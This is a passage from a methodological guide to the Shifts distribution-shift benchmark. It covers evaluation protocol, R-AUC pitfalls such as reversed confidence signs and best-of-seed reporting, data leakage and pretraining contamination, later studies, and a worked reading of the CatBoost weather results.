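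2. **Train and tune on matched data.** The organisers did this for the ship baselines.
3. **Keep the shift labels out.** Climate, city and hospital should not be inputs, and they should not guide the choice of settings.
4. **Fix the uncertainty score.** Before opening the evaluation set, write down the formula, which direction means "less sure", the threshold for an acceptable error and the number of models in the ensemble.
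5. **Run the evaluation once.** Save the prediction, error and uncertainty score for every example, so that others can recalculate the results.
6. **Report matched, shifted and combined results.** Each needs the plain error next to R-AUC. ROC-AUC needs both groups, so it has only a combined value.

Step 3 is easy to break by accident. A team that picks the settings with the best score on the shifted half of the development set is using the shift label, because that label determined which data went into that half. The 2021 weather track let entrants use the development set only to judge finished models, which is a good rule to keep.

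All three results in step 6 are necessary because readers can't calculate the combined R-AUC from the other two. For a single behavioural cloning network in the vehicle task, R-AUC is 11.17 on matched data and 20.84 on shifted data. Weighting these by the number of vehicles gives 13.10, but the published combined value is 12.91. The combined curve comes from a single ranking of all the vehicles, so the expert can take more of them from one group than from the other.

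Repeated training runs show how much of a difference could be chance. On the translation development set, Malinin and colleagues report an R-AUC of 33.22 for single models, with a standard deviation of 0.48, and 32.87 for the ensemble. The ensemble's lead of 0.35 is smaller than the standard deviation. On the evaluation set, the lead is 0.23 and the standard deviation is only 0.06, so the improvement is more convincing there.

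Ensemble scores also vary between runs, but the published ensemble results don't include a measure of this spread. Measuring it requires training several complete ensembles. Drawing different groups of ten from a pool of twenty models takes less compute, but the groups share members, so their scores will vary less than those of independent ensembles.

Changing the seed also leaves the test data unchanged, so it can't show whether a result depends on a few patients or storms. Researchers can check this by resampling whole patients or whole spells of weather and recalculating the scores.

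### Common mistakes and how to spot them

**Tuning on shifted development data** makes a model look robust on that set but not on the evaluation set. Models normally do somewhat worse on the evaluation set anyway, because its shift is usually larger. The CatBoost ensemble's temperature error (RMSE) is 0.61 degrees higher on shifted than on matched data in the development set, and 0.85 degrees higher in the evaluation set. If this gap grows much more for a new model, its developers may have fitted it to the development shift.

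**Comparing a large ensemble with one small model** makes the benefit of ensembling look like a benefit of the new method. Ensembling alone gives ten CatBoost models a 42% lower R-AUC for temperature than a single model. A fair table compares one model with one model and ten with ten, and lists the training time for each.

**Quoting R-AUC without the mean error** makes it unclear whether an improvement came from better predictions or better uncertainty scores. With both numbers, a reader can compare R-AUC with half the mean error, which is the value it would take if the predictions were ranked at random. A percentage improvement with no named measure is even less useful. Clean Shipping International reports that the winning ship entry was 13% better than the baseline but doesn't say on which measure, so the gain could be in the power estimates, the uncertainty scores or both.

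**Reversing the sign of a confidence score** sends the safest predictions to the expert first. For errors averaged over examples, the R-AUCs of a score and its reverse add up to the mean error, because reversing the list changes the weight of each error in the earlier formula from k − ½ to N − (k − ½). The precipitation ensemble has an error rate of 0.427 and an R-AUC of 0.164, so reversing the sign would give an R-AUC of 0.263. An R-AUC above half the mean error therefore suggests a reversed sign, although a very poor score can also cause it. This rule doesn't apply to the lesion task, where nDSC is not an average over voxels.

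A reader can usually detect **a changed split** from the size of the data. The *Weather Forecast Dataset* page in the documentation for whylogs, a software library, describes a version of the weather data with renamed features, only some of the original columns and a sample of the records. This version is fine for demonstrating software, but scores on it can't be used to rank a model against the Shifts baselines. The organisers supply tools for splitting the weather and vehicle data in other ways, and a study that uses them should retrain the baselines on the new split.

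### Leakage

The repository page gave 1 November 2021 as the planned release date for the evaluation answers to the first three tasks. That was before the contest's extended deadline of 7 November, so the actual release was probably later. Since the release, only self-discipline has stopped researchers from choosing a model by its evaluation score.

Reporting the best of several random seeds, even innocently, can make a method look better than it is. Among single CatBoost models that predict temperature, R-AUC has a standard deviation of 0.063 across seeds. If these scores are normally distributed, the best of ten seeds will on average score about 0.10 lower than a typical one, an apparent improvement of 4%. The first and third teams in the 2021 weather track were only 1.6% apart.

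Another risk is that a language model may have trained on the benchmark's text. The English text of the Reddit comments and the evaluation news was online before the organisers built the benchmark, and the Russian translations became available with the dataset. It is unknown whether any particular model trained on either, and web searches found no study that tested this.

A model trained on the English text but not the reference translations might be more confident about those sentences, which could affect the uncertainty test. Training on the Russian references would be worse, because the model could reproduce their wording and get an inflated GLEU score.

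Even if a language model hasn't memorised any test sentences, the Reddit text may not be a shift for it. The text is "shifted" only relative to the benchmark's own training set, and the model may already have trained on large amounts of informal writing. Good results would then show that the model translates slang well, but not that it copes with distribution shift. A cleaner test would use comments written after the model's training cutoff, with new translations made under the same instructions.

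Anyone who knew the place and time of a record in the weather dataset could look up the correct temperature, because the station readings came from NOAA, the American weather agency. The organisers withheld places and times from contestants in the evaluation phase, but the full dataset includes them. A weather model pretrained on records from 2018 and 2019 could have learned from the test weeks.

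For the lesion scans, the overlap is certain, because all but the Lausanne scans come from public datasets. A network pretrained on public multiple sclerosis data may therefore have trained on scans from the official "unseen" hospital. *Shifts 2022*, an unofficial copy of Part 2, advises users to remove duplicates before also testing a model on those public datasets. The Lausanne scans don't have this overlap, so they are the best test in the benchmark if the server still works.

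### How later studies have used the data

Researchers in tabular learning have mostly used the weather data to study accuracy under shift. *Wild-Tab* (2023) includes the temperature task, with more than 4 million records in the canonical partition, alongside the real and synthetic ship data. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) uses the same three datasets to assess robustness. Measuring accuracy or robustness in this way doesn't require an uncertainty score. Some medical work doesn't require one either. *Self-supervised Brain Lesion Generation for Effective Data Augmentation of Medical Images* (Huo, Ourselin and Sparks, 2024) uses Shifts scans to test whether adding artificial lesions to training images helps a model outline lesions more accurately.

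An accuracy score alone allows a limited comparison with the retention results. The winner of the 2021 weather track had an R-AUC of 1.141. A model with random uncertainty scores would need an RMSE of about 1.51 degrees over the whole evaluation set to match that. The CatBoost ensemble reaches that RMSE only on matched data, and its RMSE over the whole set is 2.00. A slightly better RMSE therefore doesn't make up for a tabular method's lack of useful uncertainty scores.

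Studies of the vehicle data have kept more of the original test. Wiederer and colleagues tested both shift detection and the uncertainty estimates, Kose and colleagues tested how closely uncertainty follows error, and De Vita and colleagues tested only shift detection. Gilles and colleagues tested predictors across datasets, a related but different problem because datasets also differ in how they record and process traffic.

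Web searches found no 2025 or 2026 test of a pretrained model on the weather or vehicle data. It is therefore unclear whether broad pretraining would narrow the gap between matched and shifted data more than ensembles did.

### Reading a published result

The organisers' cloud and precipitation results are a good example to practise on because each prediction is either right or wrong. The table lists the 2021 paper's CatBoost scores on the evaluation set. Macro F1 averages the F1 of each weather class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

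| Measure | Single model | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matched | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy, shifted | 44.5% | 46.7% |
| Accuracy, combined | 55.5% | 57.3% |
| Macro F1, matched | 42.9% | 44.1% |
| Macro F1, shifted | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| R-AUC | 0.180 | 0.164 |
| F1 at 95% retention | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| ROC-AUC, confidence | – | 66.2% |
| ROC-AUC, mutual information | – | 83.4% |

Accuracy is the first thing to check. The ensemble loses 21.5 points under shift and the single model loses 22.2, so ensembling barely reduces the drop. Part of the drop comes from the mix of weather, since the most common class is less common in the shifted data. The ensemble beats a constant guess by 30.3 points on matched data and by 16.7 on shifted data, so it loses nearly half of its advantage.

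Macro F1 falls by half, more steeply than accuracy. Snow and sleet must be rare in records from May to July, even in cold climates, and a few mistakes on a rare class can bring its F1 close to zero. The drop may therefore overstate how much the predictions worsen. The paper reports a macro F1 of 17.4% for a constant guess on the combined data, which looks wrong. The guessed class would have an F1 of about 51% and the other eight would have zero, for an average of 5.6%.

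The ensemble's R-AUC of 0.164 is below 0.214, half its error rate, so its uncertainty scores help find errors. Its F1 at 95% retention implies that about 68% of the predictions in the least certain 5% were wrong, compared with 43% of all predictions. Handing that 5% to an expert would raise the accuracy of the remaining predictions only from 57.3% to about 58.7%. A forecaster who wanted reliable predictions would have to hand over far more than 5%.

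A score that marked every wrong prediction and nothing else would detect shift with a ROC-AUC of about 61%, because errors are more common in the shifted data but many also occur in the unshifted data. Confidence does better, at 66.2%. Conversely, a score that marked every shifted record and nothing else would have an R-AUC of about 0.187, clearly worse than the ensemble's 0.164.

Mutual information detects shift much better than confidence does and is only slightly worse at finding errors. Its F1-AUC is 57.0%, compared with 58.2% for confidence. For a model with this accuracy, random scores would get about 48% and perfect ones 71%, so confidence achieves about 43% of the possible improvement over random scores and mutual information about 38%. A forecaster who wants one score for both purposes could reasonably choose mutual information.
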